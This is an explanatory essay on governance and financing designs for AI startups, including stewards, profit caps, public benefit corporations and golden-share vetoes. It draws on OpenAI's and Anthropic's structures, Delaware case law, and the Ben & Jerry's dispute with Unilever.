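# Governance and capital-structure designs for steering AI startups toward public safety: golden shares, staged funding, liability and regulatory charters

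## Why look beyond handing over control and capping profits?

Aligned Structuring means dividing a startup's control and profits so that public interests come before profit. The legal scholar Gad Weiss introduced the term in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) to describe OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build large general-purpose AI models. Both companies gave control to people with no financial stake in the business. OpenAI also capped what its investors and employees could earn. Both choices came from a worry that ordinary owners collect the profits from a risky product while the rest of the world carries most of the risk.

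There are other tools besides transferring control and capping profits. A government or a charity can hold a single share that carries a veto. Investors can release their money in instalments, on safety conditions. Legislatures can make owners and lenders pay more of the cost of an accident, or write a company's governance into its licence to operate. Companies can change what employees earn and what they vote on. Whether any of these would work better depends on what goes wrong with control transfers and profit caps, and understanding that requires knowing how startups raise money.

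### How a startup divides power and money

A startup's founders have an idea and some expertise but little cash. Venture capital firms (VCs) supply cash in exchange for shares. They expect most of their investments to fail and count on a few enormous successes to cover the losses. Large technology companies also invest, and often want something besides a financial return, such as early access to a new technology or a big customer for their cloud computing business.

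A share can carry two kinds of rights. Control rights are legal powers to decide or block what the company does, such as votes, board seats and vetoes. Cash-flow rights are legal claims on its profits or on the sale price if someone buys the company.

A startup is controlled mainly through its board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Founders usually fill the whole board at the start. Each VC that leads a large funding round then tends to take a seat, until founders and investors have equal numbers, perhaps with a jointly chosen tie-breaker. In older startups, investors may hold a majority. Investors also bargain for vetoes over particular decisions, so they have real power well before they have the most seats. Fan and Nguyen (2025) note in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the stockholders such a board answers to are often a group of VC firms.

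Founders and employees hold common stock, while investors hold convertible preferred stock, which lets them either take their money back first when the company is sold or convert to common stock and share in the proceeds. If an investor paid $10 million for a fifth of a startup that later sells for $20 million, the investor takes back the $10 million before the common stockholders get anything. If the startup sells for $200 million, the investor converts and takes a fifth, or $40 million. Nobody's gains are capped, which is why founders and employees accept low salaries and VCs accept so many failures.

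Most startups are Delaware corporations, and most of their charters follow a model form. Delaware law is usually read to require directors to serve shareholders and to let them look after other people only where doing so raises shareholder value in the long run. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its planned share offering, gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. PBCs are rare among startups. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, compared with some 50,000 venture investments overall.

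### What OpenAI and Anthropic built

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power, which donors were unlikely to give. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes while the nonprofit's board kept control. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment had to return $1 billion before the cap took effect. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that they were in single digits.

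The 2019 design also had rules against conflicts of interest. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company at a time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost everything they had put in. OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025.

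Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a PBC and did not cap profits. In 2023 they added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. A special class of stock lets them choose a growing number of Anthropic's directors and eventually most of them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside counsel to Anthropic, presented the trust as a novel way to make AI development safe and responsible through corporate governance. Anthropic has since announced that trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined it.

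Two details limit the trust's power. Its stock comes with "protective provisions", which in startup finance normally give the holder a veto, but the provisions Anthropic described entitle the trustees only to notice of major changes. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also use a "failsafe" to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

Weiss uses the term "alignment stewards" for people, such as OpenAI's nonprofit board members or Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake and hold control rights in order to protect the public. Weiss asks whether policymakers should want other AI startups to have such stewards, and sets two conditions. The structure must improve decisions about safety and ethics at a range of startups, not just rare ones, and it must not destroy more value than it protects by depriving useful companies of capital and talent. Weiss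 concludes that the designs tried so far struggle with both.

### Control on paper and control in fact

A steward may hold every vote and still have to do what somebody else wants, because those who supply something the company cannot do without have informal control over it. VCs get this control by investing in stages. A startup that is running out of cash needs the next round, and if its existing investors refuse, outsiders will suspect bad news. Technology companies get informal control by supplying computing power along with money. Founders have it when investors and staff would follow them if they left.

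Weiss uses a numerical example to show that even a perfect steward, who wants only what is best for society, will sometimes give way. A startup has a product with a net value to society of V. Adding a safety feature would raise that value by 10 but make the product somewhat less profitable. The investor who holds the cash does not care about V and threatens to shut the company down unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. A shutdown is worth 0 to society, so the threat leaves the steward choosing between V and 0 instead of between V + 10 and 0.

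| Value without the feature (V) | Value with the feature | Steward's choice without pressure | Steward's choice under pressure | Loss to society from the pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature, then release (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature, then release (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

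At V = −15 the product is so harmful that even the feature would not make it worth releasing, so the investor's threat changes nothing. At −5 the steward stops a harmful release, but society loses the safe version it could have had. In the bottom row, the product is already worth having without the feature, so a steward who cares about society gives in and ships the less safe version. The steward fails to get the feature because the investor knows the steward is reasonable, not because anyone is corrupt. Only someone who refused to release anything but the safest version would be immune to the threat, and Weiss thinks such a "fundamentalist" would do harm by blocking products that on balance help people.

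I'd put less weight on the example than its neatness invites.

The investor's threat to force a shutdown works only if it is believable, and the investor would lose its own money in a shutdown too. Since the safer product is only somewhat less profitable, an investor that wants profit would often do better to wait. The threat is far more believable from an investor that would lose little if the startup failed, such as a technology company that could hire the staff and continue the work itself.

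That is roughly what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Fan and Nguyen describe the sequence of events. On 17 November the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed his ally Greg Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned the same day. By 18 November, under pressure from investors and employees, the board was reportedly exploring Altman's return. On the 19th it appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. On the 20th Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them.

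Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat, joined by two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. The board had lost support even among people who had been on its side. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, recounts that Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired, signed the staff letter, as did Mira Murati, the technology chief who had earlier brought complaints about Altman's management to the board.

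Investors and employees brought this about without needing a vote. The board had undisputed legal power to dismiss Altman, and the dismissal was legally effective, but the company was about to lose nearly all its staff. Still, the episode is an imperfect test of stewardship, because the directors were not blocking a dangerous product and gave staff little explanation of what they were doing. A board that had prepared its case, or had kept Sutskever and Murati on its side, might have held out for longer. Altman also did not win everything at once, since he returned without a board seat and regained one only later.

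Dependence also changes with a company's circumstances. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so no single investor could now leave it short of cash. But it still depends on suppliers for computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure in the same filing. A supplier cannot simply walk away from a signed lease, but a company with obligations on that scale needs revenue to meet them, and a steward who delays a profitable product has to take those payments into account.

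### Good intentions and good judgement

Even if a steward has real control, society gains only if the steward makes better decisions than the founders or investors would have. Weiss analyses this using two concepts from the corporate-law scholars Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire. A conflict cost is the harm done when a decision-maker has the wrong incentives, as when a manager releases a dangerous product to earn a bonus. A competence cost is the harm done when a decision-maker misjudges, by releasing something dangerous in good faith or holding back something safe.

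Taking away a steward's financial stake lowers conflict costs but doesn't make the steward more competent. It may lead to less competent stewards, because founders have usually spent years on the technology, while outside directors see it at board meetings. Advice from the founders only partly makes up for this, because a steward who suspects them of chasing profit may block a feature even when they correctly say it is safe.

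How much this matters depends on the product. Weiss imagines an AI system that selects targets for nuclear missiles. Losing control of it would obviously be a catastrophe, so the hard part is the technical question of how likely it is to go wrong. A system that builds personal music playlists is easy to understand technically, but it takes some knowledge of society to see whether it might narrow people's exposure to other cultures. A steward with a background in public policy could therefore be the best judge of the playlist system but a poor judge of the missile system.

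There are objections to the comparison with founders. Much of the research behind it concerns young startups, where knowledge of the product is mostly in the founders' heads, and Weiss accepts that outsiders catch up as a technology matures. The founders of a large AI company also depend on what their staff tell them. And companies can appoint stewards with technical knowledge. For example, one of Anthropic's first trustees was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation.

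Even skilled stewards can be ignorant if insiders do not pass on what they know. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports Murati's sworn testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe the statement was true. If a technology chief has trouble finding out whether a model needs a safety review, part-time directors will have more trouble. Technical expertise on the board helps with this only if the directors can also get the facts for themselves.

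### What a profit cap misses

A cap on profits is meant to change the owners' own incentives. Most people will give up some money to avoid harming others, but perhaps not a fortune. If owners can't make a fortune, the reasoning goes, they will be more willing to accept a delay or an expensive precaution.

The cap can only do this to owners who mainly want a financial return on their shares, and many investors in AI do not. By Weiss's figures, deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, up to mid-October. In a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. For example, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising its technology, up to but not including artificial general intelligence,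 or AI that matches people across most tasks. Brockman said that OpenAI could choose whether to license its technology. Even so, whatever Microsoft earned by building that technology into its own products was outside any cap on its OpenAI stake. An owner who sells goods or services to the startup can also earn money outside the cap.

Weiss also objects that a cap can turn an owner against safety spending that an ordinary shareholder would support. Suppose a startup, Alpha, has an expected sale value of $100 million and two equal owners, Romeo and Juliette. Only Romeo's payout is capped. A safety feature has a 50% chance of raising Alpha's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, because it costs money to build. On average Alpha gains $5 million, so Juliette gains $2.5 million and votes for the feature.

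Romeo's vote depends on his cap. A cap of $500 million has no effect, so he is in the same position as Juliette. With a cap of $5 million, he gets $5 million whatever happens, so even a slight concern for the public is enough for him to vote yes. With a cap of $50 million, the cap equals what he already expects to receive. If the feature succeeds, his half is worth $60 million but he still collects $50 million. If it fails, he collects $45 million. He would lose $2.5 million on average, so he votes no unless he cares enough about the public to accept that loss.

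This result depends on treating safety spending as a gamble, but much of it is closer to insurance. Suppose instead that Alpha is worth $120 million but has a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe it out, and that spending $10 million on safety would remove the danger. Juliette's expected payout falls from $57 million to $55 million if Alpha spends the money, so she votes no. Romeo's rises from $47.5 million to a certain $50 million, his cap, so he votes yes. His share of the spending comes out of profit above his cap, so it costs him nothing and protects his payout.

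So a cap near an owner's expected payout makes that owner financially cautious. That caution is likely to favour safety measures that guard against ruin and to discourage long-term ones that pay off by making the company more valuable. The right cap is also hard to set, because a successful startup's value can rise a hundredfold, and a cap that was irrelevant one year may become decisive a few years later.

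### What a different legal form adds

OpenAI and Anthropic both avoided the ordinary corporation, partly because they feared shareholders would sue directors who put safety first. Weiss thinks this fear is overstated. Directors can nearly always argue that an unsafe product is bad for business in the long run. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. Investors can also promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions, though courts enforce such promises only within limits. VCs hardly ever sue founders, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals.

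The PBC form gives the public very little protection against the opposite danger, a board that neglects safety. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, courts defer to the directors' judgement about the balance, and no such suit has been reported in Delaware. Anthropic said it created its trust partly because the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. OpenAI's original form, a partnership and later a limited liability company, was flexible enough to bind managers to the mission by contract. But an ordinary corporation can get much of the same effect by writing a steward's veto into its charter or a shareholder agreement, as startups already do for their investors.

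Outside litigation has not filled the gap. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman over its move away from its nonprofit origins and lost in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The PBC form has one use that this argument passes over a little quickly. It lets directors admit that they knowingly gave up shareholder value for the public's sake. That admission would leave them legally exposed in an ordinary corporation, whose protections work best for directors who describe every precaution as good for shareholders. The PBC form forces nobody to act, but this freedom has some value for a company that may one day have to explain why it is not releasing its most profitable product.

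### The price of being unusual

Startups are structured alike because the standard arrangement persuades strangers to commit money or years of work. VCs want a say in when the company is sold, and a steward who can block a sale makes their investment riskier, so they will pay less for it. A fund that depends on a few huge winners has little use for an investment that cannot become one because its profits are capped. Employees can get uncapped shares elsewhere. Founders may work less hard on a company if a steward could remove them on debatable grounds. Even an unfamiliar legal form makes it harder to raise money, because a VC looks at dozens of companies for each one it backs and may move on to the next.

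OpenAI and Anthropic could accept these drawbacks because investors were so eager to fund them. Anthropic's first three large rounds raised $124 million, $580 million and $450 million, when the median startup at the same stages was raising $11 million, $23 million and $25 million. These figures give Weiss good reason to doubt that an ordinary startup could do the same. It is much less certain how much capital or talent a typical AI startup would lose by appointing a steward, because nobody has measured it. The claim that society would also lose assumes that a slowdown would hold back mostly beneficial products.

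### Why formal rights are still worth having

The behaviour of the people with the most at stake suggests that legal structure still matters. Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of 2024 reportedly made their money conditional on an end to the profit cap. They would have had little reason to demand this if the cap did not matter, as Weiss concedes in a footnote. Anthropic's founders have as much informal influence as anyone in the industry, yet they are taking a share with 50.1% of the general votes as the company goes public, according to the Anthropic filing. OpenAI's board could not have dismissed Altman, even for five days, without formal power. Informal control makes a legal right harder to use, but how much harder depends on the situation. The consequences of using it may be ruinous when the whole staff threatens to leave, and quite bearable when a steward wants to delay one product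 by a month.

Two companies are also a very small sample. Weiss acknowledges this in a blog post for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) and therefore bases the argument on theory rather than on either firm's record. Two cases are too few for OpenAI's troubles to prove that stewards fail or for Anthropic's growth to prove that they are affordable. In the same post, Weiss leaves open the possibility that other governance and capital structures for startups would protect the public better.

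### Five tests for any alternative

Weiss's two conditions can help assess those other designs. One is that a structure must work, which means avoiding the three problems with existing structures: informal pressure, poor judgement, and incentives that backfire. The other is that its drawbacks must not outweigh the protection it provides. For most companies, that depends on whether they could adopt the structure and still raise money.

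Neither condition accounts for competitors. The table above gives a shutdown the value 0, which assumes that the product disappears with the company. If a rival will release an equivalent product without the safety feature whatever the steward does, then at V = −5 the public loses 5 either way, and the steward gives up the company without helping the public. AI companies are aware of this problem. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a competitive race. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's 2026 filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

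That makes five tests:

1. Does the design hold under financial pressure, when someone who supplies money, computing power or talent threatens to withdraw it?
2. Is the person or body that decides competent, with both the skill to judge a risk and access to the facts?
3. Does the design create bad incentives of its own, such as a reason to hide problems or to oppose useful spending on safety?
4. Can an ordinary startup afford it, or only a company that investors are already fighting over?
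5. Does it still protect the public if rivals do not have to follow the same rules?

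## What is a golden share, and how would one for AI safety work?

A golden share is a share with little or no claim on profits that lets its holder block specified decisions or appoint directors. Golden shares date from the 1980s, when the British government privatized state-owned companies but kept special shares with vetoes so it could keep protecting the public interest. A charity, a trust or a private company can also hold one.

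Majority control is much broader than a golden share's veto. Whoever has most of the votes chooses the board and, through it, can initiate actions such as hiring a chief executive or launching a product, while a veto can only block the actions on its list. Founders can get majority control through super-voting stock, which typically carries ten votes per share and lets them win shareholder votes while owning a minority of the company. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, went further in 2017 and sold shares with no votes to the public. Unlike the holder of a golden share, founders with super-voting stock gain when the company's value rises.

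A golden share is most similar to an ordinary investor's veto. In law, both are protective provisions in the charter or a contract. But a golden share for public safety gives the veto to someone who has no return to protect, whereas a venture capital firm that can block a sale uses its veto to protect its own return and will usually drop its objection for a better price.

### Steward-ownership

The steward-ownership movement, which is small, uses private golden shares to protect companies' missions. Its supporters want control of a company to stay with people who work in it or share its purpose. The Finnish company Sharetribe, which makes software for running online marketplaces, adopted the model in 2018. *Steward-ownership* (2021), the Purpose Foundation's guidebook for lawyers, describes Sharetribe's four classes of share. People active in the company hold A-shares, which carry votes but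 no dividends. The Purpose Foundation holds a B-share, a 1% stake that pays no dividends but lets the foundation block a sale of the company or any charter change that would undermine steward-ownership. Investors hold C-shares, which carry dividends but no votes. Founders and early staff hold D-shares on similar terms, with a cap on what they can earn.

Sharetribe sold its investor shares for €20 each in its last funding round before the guidebook appeared. It must spend 40% of its annual profits buying them back at €100 each. If any are left after ten years, it must use spare cash to buy them, refinance, or put all its operating earnings toward buying them until none remain. The company therefore has both a golden share and a cap on investors' profits, set at five times what they paid.

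According to Thomas (2022), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, the foundation's own charter obliges it to veto any attempted sale and any change that would recombine votes and dividends. In the American version of the model, which starts from a Delaware PBC, the share's owner must be a trust, foundation or tax-exempt body whose constitution requires it to use the veto for the mission, and the people who decide on its behalf may not profit from the decision. Thomas found two American companies using the model, the clothing maker Ziel and the art seller Creative Action Network.

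Thomas's main criticism is that these vetoes do not cover most of what matters. A clothing company can abandon its environmental mission by switching to a cheaper, dirtier supplier, which requires no shareholder vote and is not covered by the golden share. The model may make such drift from the mission harder to correct, because investors have no votes and cannot replace the directors. Thomas suggests giving investors conditional powers to intervene, which would bring back some of the outside pressure that the structure was meant to keep out.

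The model also makes it hard to raise money. Ziel's founder, Marleen Vogelaar, had co-founded Shapeways, a 3D-printing company that raised nearly $50 million. Even so, Thomas could find only three investors who had bought into Ziel over five years. Vogelaar said many investors were reluctant to give up votes and worried about their returns. Some of that reluctance comes from capped payouts and the loss of votes, and a golden share requires neither. An AI startup could give its investors ordinary preferred stock and add one share with a safety veto. That should deter investors less, but nobody has tested how much they would mind the veto.

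### Designing one for AI safety

According to the guidebook, the golden shareholder has no say in a company's daily operations. A share meant to protect the public from AI would have to give its holder that say, because training and releasing models are part of an AI company's daily operations.

The designer first has to choose who will hold the share. A foundation can apply a fixed rule reliably but may know little about AI. A safety organisation knows more but may depend on donations from people who own AI companies. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, suggest that safety organisations or the government could appoint one or a few directors, and compare this to a proposal to give regulators a golden share in the largest banks. They also point out that nobody outside can hold a board to account when it chooses its own successors,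 and the same would be true of a foundation with a veto. Thomas warns that a holder might close, change its policies, or raise its fees once the company cannot easily replace it. If nobody else qualifies, the company may have to buy the share back, which would end the protection. A charter could reduce that risk by naming a replacement holder in advance.

A golden share also needs a list of the decisions its holder can veto. Sales and charter amendments are rare and involve formal documents, so it is usually clear when one is happening. A release is much harder to define, because a company may use a model internally for months, then offer it to a few customers, and only later to everyone. A veto that applies only to the public launch would come too late to prevent any harm the model could do before then. Large training runs are easier to define, because a charter can set a threshold in computing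 power. But developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models it was meant to cover. Each decision added to the list also requires more skill from the holder and creates another chance of delay.

The charter might require the holder's consent every time, or only after some trigger. Thomas proposes something like a trigger for social enterprises. The charter would list measures of social impact, and investors could step in if the company missed them. An AI company's charter might instead activate the veto after a serious accident, or when a model fails a test of whether it gives dangerous help with biological weapons. Most startups would never set off such a trigger, so adopting it would restrict them little. But staff would have a reason not to look too hard for bad results. Treating a missing or late test as a failed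 one would remove part of that incentive, though staff might still be tempted to run an easy test.

If the company runs all the tests, the holder must rely for evidence on the people it is supposed to check. Murati's testimony about a disputed safety review at OpenAI shows that this reliance can cause serious problems even for a senior insider. The holder would therefore need access to documents and staff, and the right to choose outside testers at the company's expense. The charter should also specify who bears the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, the company can go ahead if the holder must show that a model is dangerous, but has to wait if it must itself show that the model is safe. In the second case, the holder needs a deadline so that it cannot block a product simply by not answering.

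The last choice is who may waive the veto. An investor can normally waive its own veto whenever it likes. A charter could require a second body to agree, or the holder's constitution could forbid any waiver, as it does for the foundation that holds Sharetribe's share. The Purpose Foundation's guidebook, however, accepts that a steward-owned company might be sold to avoid liquidation, or to another steward-owned company, provided that nobody keeps the proceeds for themselves.

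### What Delaware law allows

Delaware's corporation statute lets a charter create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, so a charter can create a class of one share that pays no dividends and require its holder's consent to specified actions. Thomas saw no obvious legal obstacle to such vetoes, although no court had ruled on the golden share model as a whole. But American lenders sometimes take golden shares that let them block a borrower's bankruptcy filing, and federal courts have refused to enforce several of these. A safety share therefore might not keep a failing AI company out of bankruptcy, where its models might be sold to pay its debts.

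A company can also grant a veto by contract, and the law on such contracts has changed quickly. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, struck down parts of an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder. The agreement required the founder's approval for a range of corporate actions, and the court held that these requirements took away powers section 141(a) of the statute reserves for the board.

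The Delaware General Assembly stepped in that summer with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which added section 122(18). The section lets a company promise a current or prospective stockholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of "one or more persons or bodies", who do not have to be stockholders. A company could apparently promise a foundation holding a single share that it will get approval from a separate panel of safety experts before each major release. The company must receive something in return for its promise, and the contract cannot override the charter.

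On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling, mainly because the shareholder who brought the case had waited nine years to sue. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that delay is a defence if the challenged act is voidable, but not if it is void, meaning that the law forbids it outright. The founder's vetoes were at most voidable, because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter. The court did not decide whether they were valid in a contract under the old law. Its reasoning suggests that a golden share can lawfully carry even sweeping vetoes if they are in the charter. Judges are still working out the decision's other effects. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void Corporate* (2026) describes a June 2026 opinion of more than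 100 pages, Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, in which the Court of Chancery examined them.

The law is unsettled on how far a veto can bind directors, who owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. According to the official explanation attached to the 2024 act, section 122(18) does not relieve directors of these duties, including when they decide whether to perform or break a contract. The section allows remedies only against the company, not the directors personally, and a court can still refuse to enforce a contract if signing or performing it would breach those duties. So a board might conclude that its duties required it to release a model over the holder's objection and let the company pay damages.

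A strong reason to put the veto in the charter is that a breach of a shareholder agreement may lead only to damages. Damages may satisfy an investor, but a foundation with no financial stake would struggle to show that it had lost any money. It would need a court to stop the release quickly, because a company cannot recall a model once outsiders have copied it. The Purpose Foundation gives similar advice to lawyers in all countries, for the same reason.

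A 2026 case shows that the question is still open. Joe Kiani, the founder of the medical technology company Masimo, had an employment agreement that promised him $35 million and 2.7 million share units if, among other things, he lost his position as chairman. Stockholders voted him off the board in 2024, and he sued in California for the payment. Masimo asked the Delaware court to strike down the agreement as a breach of fiduciary duty. *Masimo Corporation v. Kiani* (Cook, 2026) dismissed Masimo's case because the agreement sent disputes to California. *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement* (Ervine, 2026) reports that the court applied section 122(18) despite the label "employment agreement", because the contract governed who controlled the company. The ruling did not settle whether the agreement was a breach, but it means that a judge outside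 Delaware could decide whether directors may override a contractual safety veto.

The holder may have duties of its own, since a stockholder who controls a company must treat the other stockholders fairly in deals from which it benefits. Thomas argues that a golden shareholder does not owe this duty, because a veto over a few major transactions is not control and the duty applies to approving deals, not blocking them. This argument is less reassuring for a share that covers every large training run and release, which comes much closer to running the business. The definition of control is also changing. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025), in *Contract Rights and Control*, argue that Delaware's legislature overlooked the effect of section 122(18) when it narrowed the definition in March 2025.

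### When nobody can waive the veto

The choice about waivers matters most when the company is short of money. In the bottom row of Weiss's table, a product is worth 5 to society without a safety feature and 15 with it. Suppose the investor earns 12 from an unsafe release, 8 from a safe one and 0 if the company shuts down. The safe release earns less because the feature costs money and delays sales. A foundation holds a golden share that blocks any release without the feature.

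If the foundation can waive its veto, the investor can threaten to withdraw its funds unless the foundation does so. If the foundation believes the threat, it has to choose between an unsafe product worth 5 to society and a shutdown worth 0, so it waives the veto and the investor earns 12.

If the foundation cannot grant a waiver, the investor's threat is useless. The investor must choose between 8 from a safe release and 0 from a shutdown, so it pays for the feature, and society gets 15.

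A determined foundation might get the same result with an ordinary veto by refusing to waive it. The investor would then face the same choice between 8 and 0, and its threat would turn out to be a bluff. But an investor with stakes in many startups might let one fail so that the next foundation takes its threats seriously. A veto that nobody can waive removes the reward for building that reputation, and the outcome no longer depends on whether the foundation holds firm.

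Now suppose the investor would lose 2 on the safe release. If no waiver is available, the investor prefers to close the company, and society loses a product that was worth having even without the feature.

| Investor's return from a safe release | If the foundation can waive and gives in | If nobody can waive | Effect on society of ruling out waivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Unsafe release: investor 12, society 5 | Safe release: investor 8, society 15 | Gain of 10 |
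| −2 | Unsafe release: investor 12, society 5 | Shutdown: investor 0, society 0 | Loss of 5 |

With these figures, ruling out waivers is worthwhile on average if the chance that a safe release would be profitable is above one in three. At one in three, a one-third chance of gaining 10 cancels out a two-thirds chance of losing 5. If the unsafe product instead did society net harm, a shutdown would be better than releasing it, and the rigid veto would do well in both rows.

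A compromise that allowed a waiver only when a safe release would lose money would be hard to enforce, because the investor and the managers know the likely costs and the foundation does not. An investor who expects to earn 8 would have an incentive to claim that it will lose 2, since a successful claim would raise its return to 12. The exception would need audited figures and someone other than the foundation to judge them, and even then, cost estimates for a new product are easy to skew.

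A fixed rule can also require the wrong thing. In the top row of Weiss's table, the product is worth −5 to society even with the feature added, so a veto that lifts automatically once the feature is in place would let it through. The less discretion a company gives the holder, the more it relies on its founders and lawyers having foreseen the right danger when they wrote the rule. That may be reasonable for a narrow and well-understood hazard, but it is much harder to defend for models whose abilities their developers discover only after training.

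Investors will consider all this before investing. If they think the feature will probably make the product unprofitable, they may refuse to fund the startup or demand a larger stake, which would hurt companies that would never have needed the veto. A famous laboratory with several eager backers could probably accept that, but an ordinary startup might not find any investors.

### Ways round a share

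The simplest way to escape a safety commitment is to amend it. In an ordinary Delaware PBC, a simple majority of the voting shares can rewrite the public benefit or abandon PBC status. Thomas notes that this took a two-thirds vote until 2020. A golden share with a veto over charter amendments can block such changes, but only if the veto is worded broadly enough. Otherwise, the company can get a new charter by merging with another company, converting to a different legal form or moving to another state, or it can shift its riskiest work to a subsidiary the veto does not cover.

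Without such a veto, little may stop an AI company from changing its legal form. Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024, but the change was not widely noticed until 2025. Keeping the status would not have forced xAI to do much for safety, but an independent holder with a veto over changes of form could at least have demanded an explanation while there was still time to object.

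Deals that take a company's staff and technology without buying the company are much harder to guard against. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection, a chatbot developer, along with most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Amazon made a similar deal that June with Adept, which was building AI agents, and Google did the same in August with Character.AI. None of these deals was an acquisition of the startup, so a veto over a sale would probably not have applied. Inflection was a PBC and its charter still bound it after the deal, but most of the people who built its models had moved to Microsoft, which had made no such commitment.

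A carefully written golden share could cover part of such a deal. The startup has to sign the licence, so its charter can require the holder's consent before it licenses or hands over a copy of its most capable models. But a charter cannot stop employees from resigning and taking much of the company's knowledge with them. Employees' threat to resign defeated OpenAI's board in November 2023.

The possibility of such a deal also changes the worked example. When nobody could waive the veto, the investor paid for the safety feature because 8 was better than 0. But if the investor were a large technology company that could hire the team and earn 9 by building the product without the feature, it would let the startup close instead. The unsafe product would then come from a company in which nobody holds a golden share.

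## What happened at companies that gave a mission-holder special power?

Few companies have let people without a financial stake overrule investors, and even fewer have had a public dispute in which those people used that power. An ice cream maker has the longest record with this arrangement.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and said that the business was about people as well as profit. The company went public in 1984, but they kept control through a second class of stock. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let Ben & Jerry's have its own board, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors.

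*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the agreement divided power. The directors could overrule Unilever to protect the "social mission" and "brand integrity" of Ben & Jerry's, on the theory that a parent company answerable to its own investors would not reliably protect them. Unilever kept control of everything "operational" and "financial".

For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, the board under its chair, Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents of the decision boycotted Ben & Jerry's and Unilever. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and lawsuits began in the United States and Israel. Three of the legal proceedings were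 between the independent directors and Unilever, and one of those was still running in the spring of 2026. During the fight Unilever's chief executive resigned and the group lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Some of that loss had other causes, such as a fall in Unilever's shares in January 2022, when investors disliked its attempt to buy a consumer health business from the drug company GSK.

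The directors did not get what they wanted either. The Israeli company needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew its licence, so the directors could have stopped the sales by letting the licence run out. In 2022, before it expired, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so the directors could no longer end the sales. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses into a separate company, which also protected the rest of the group from anything the board did next.

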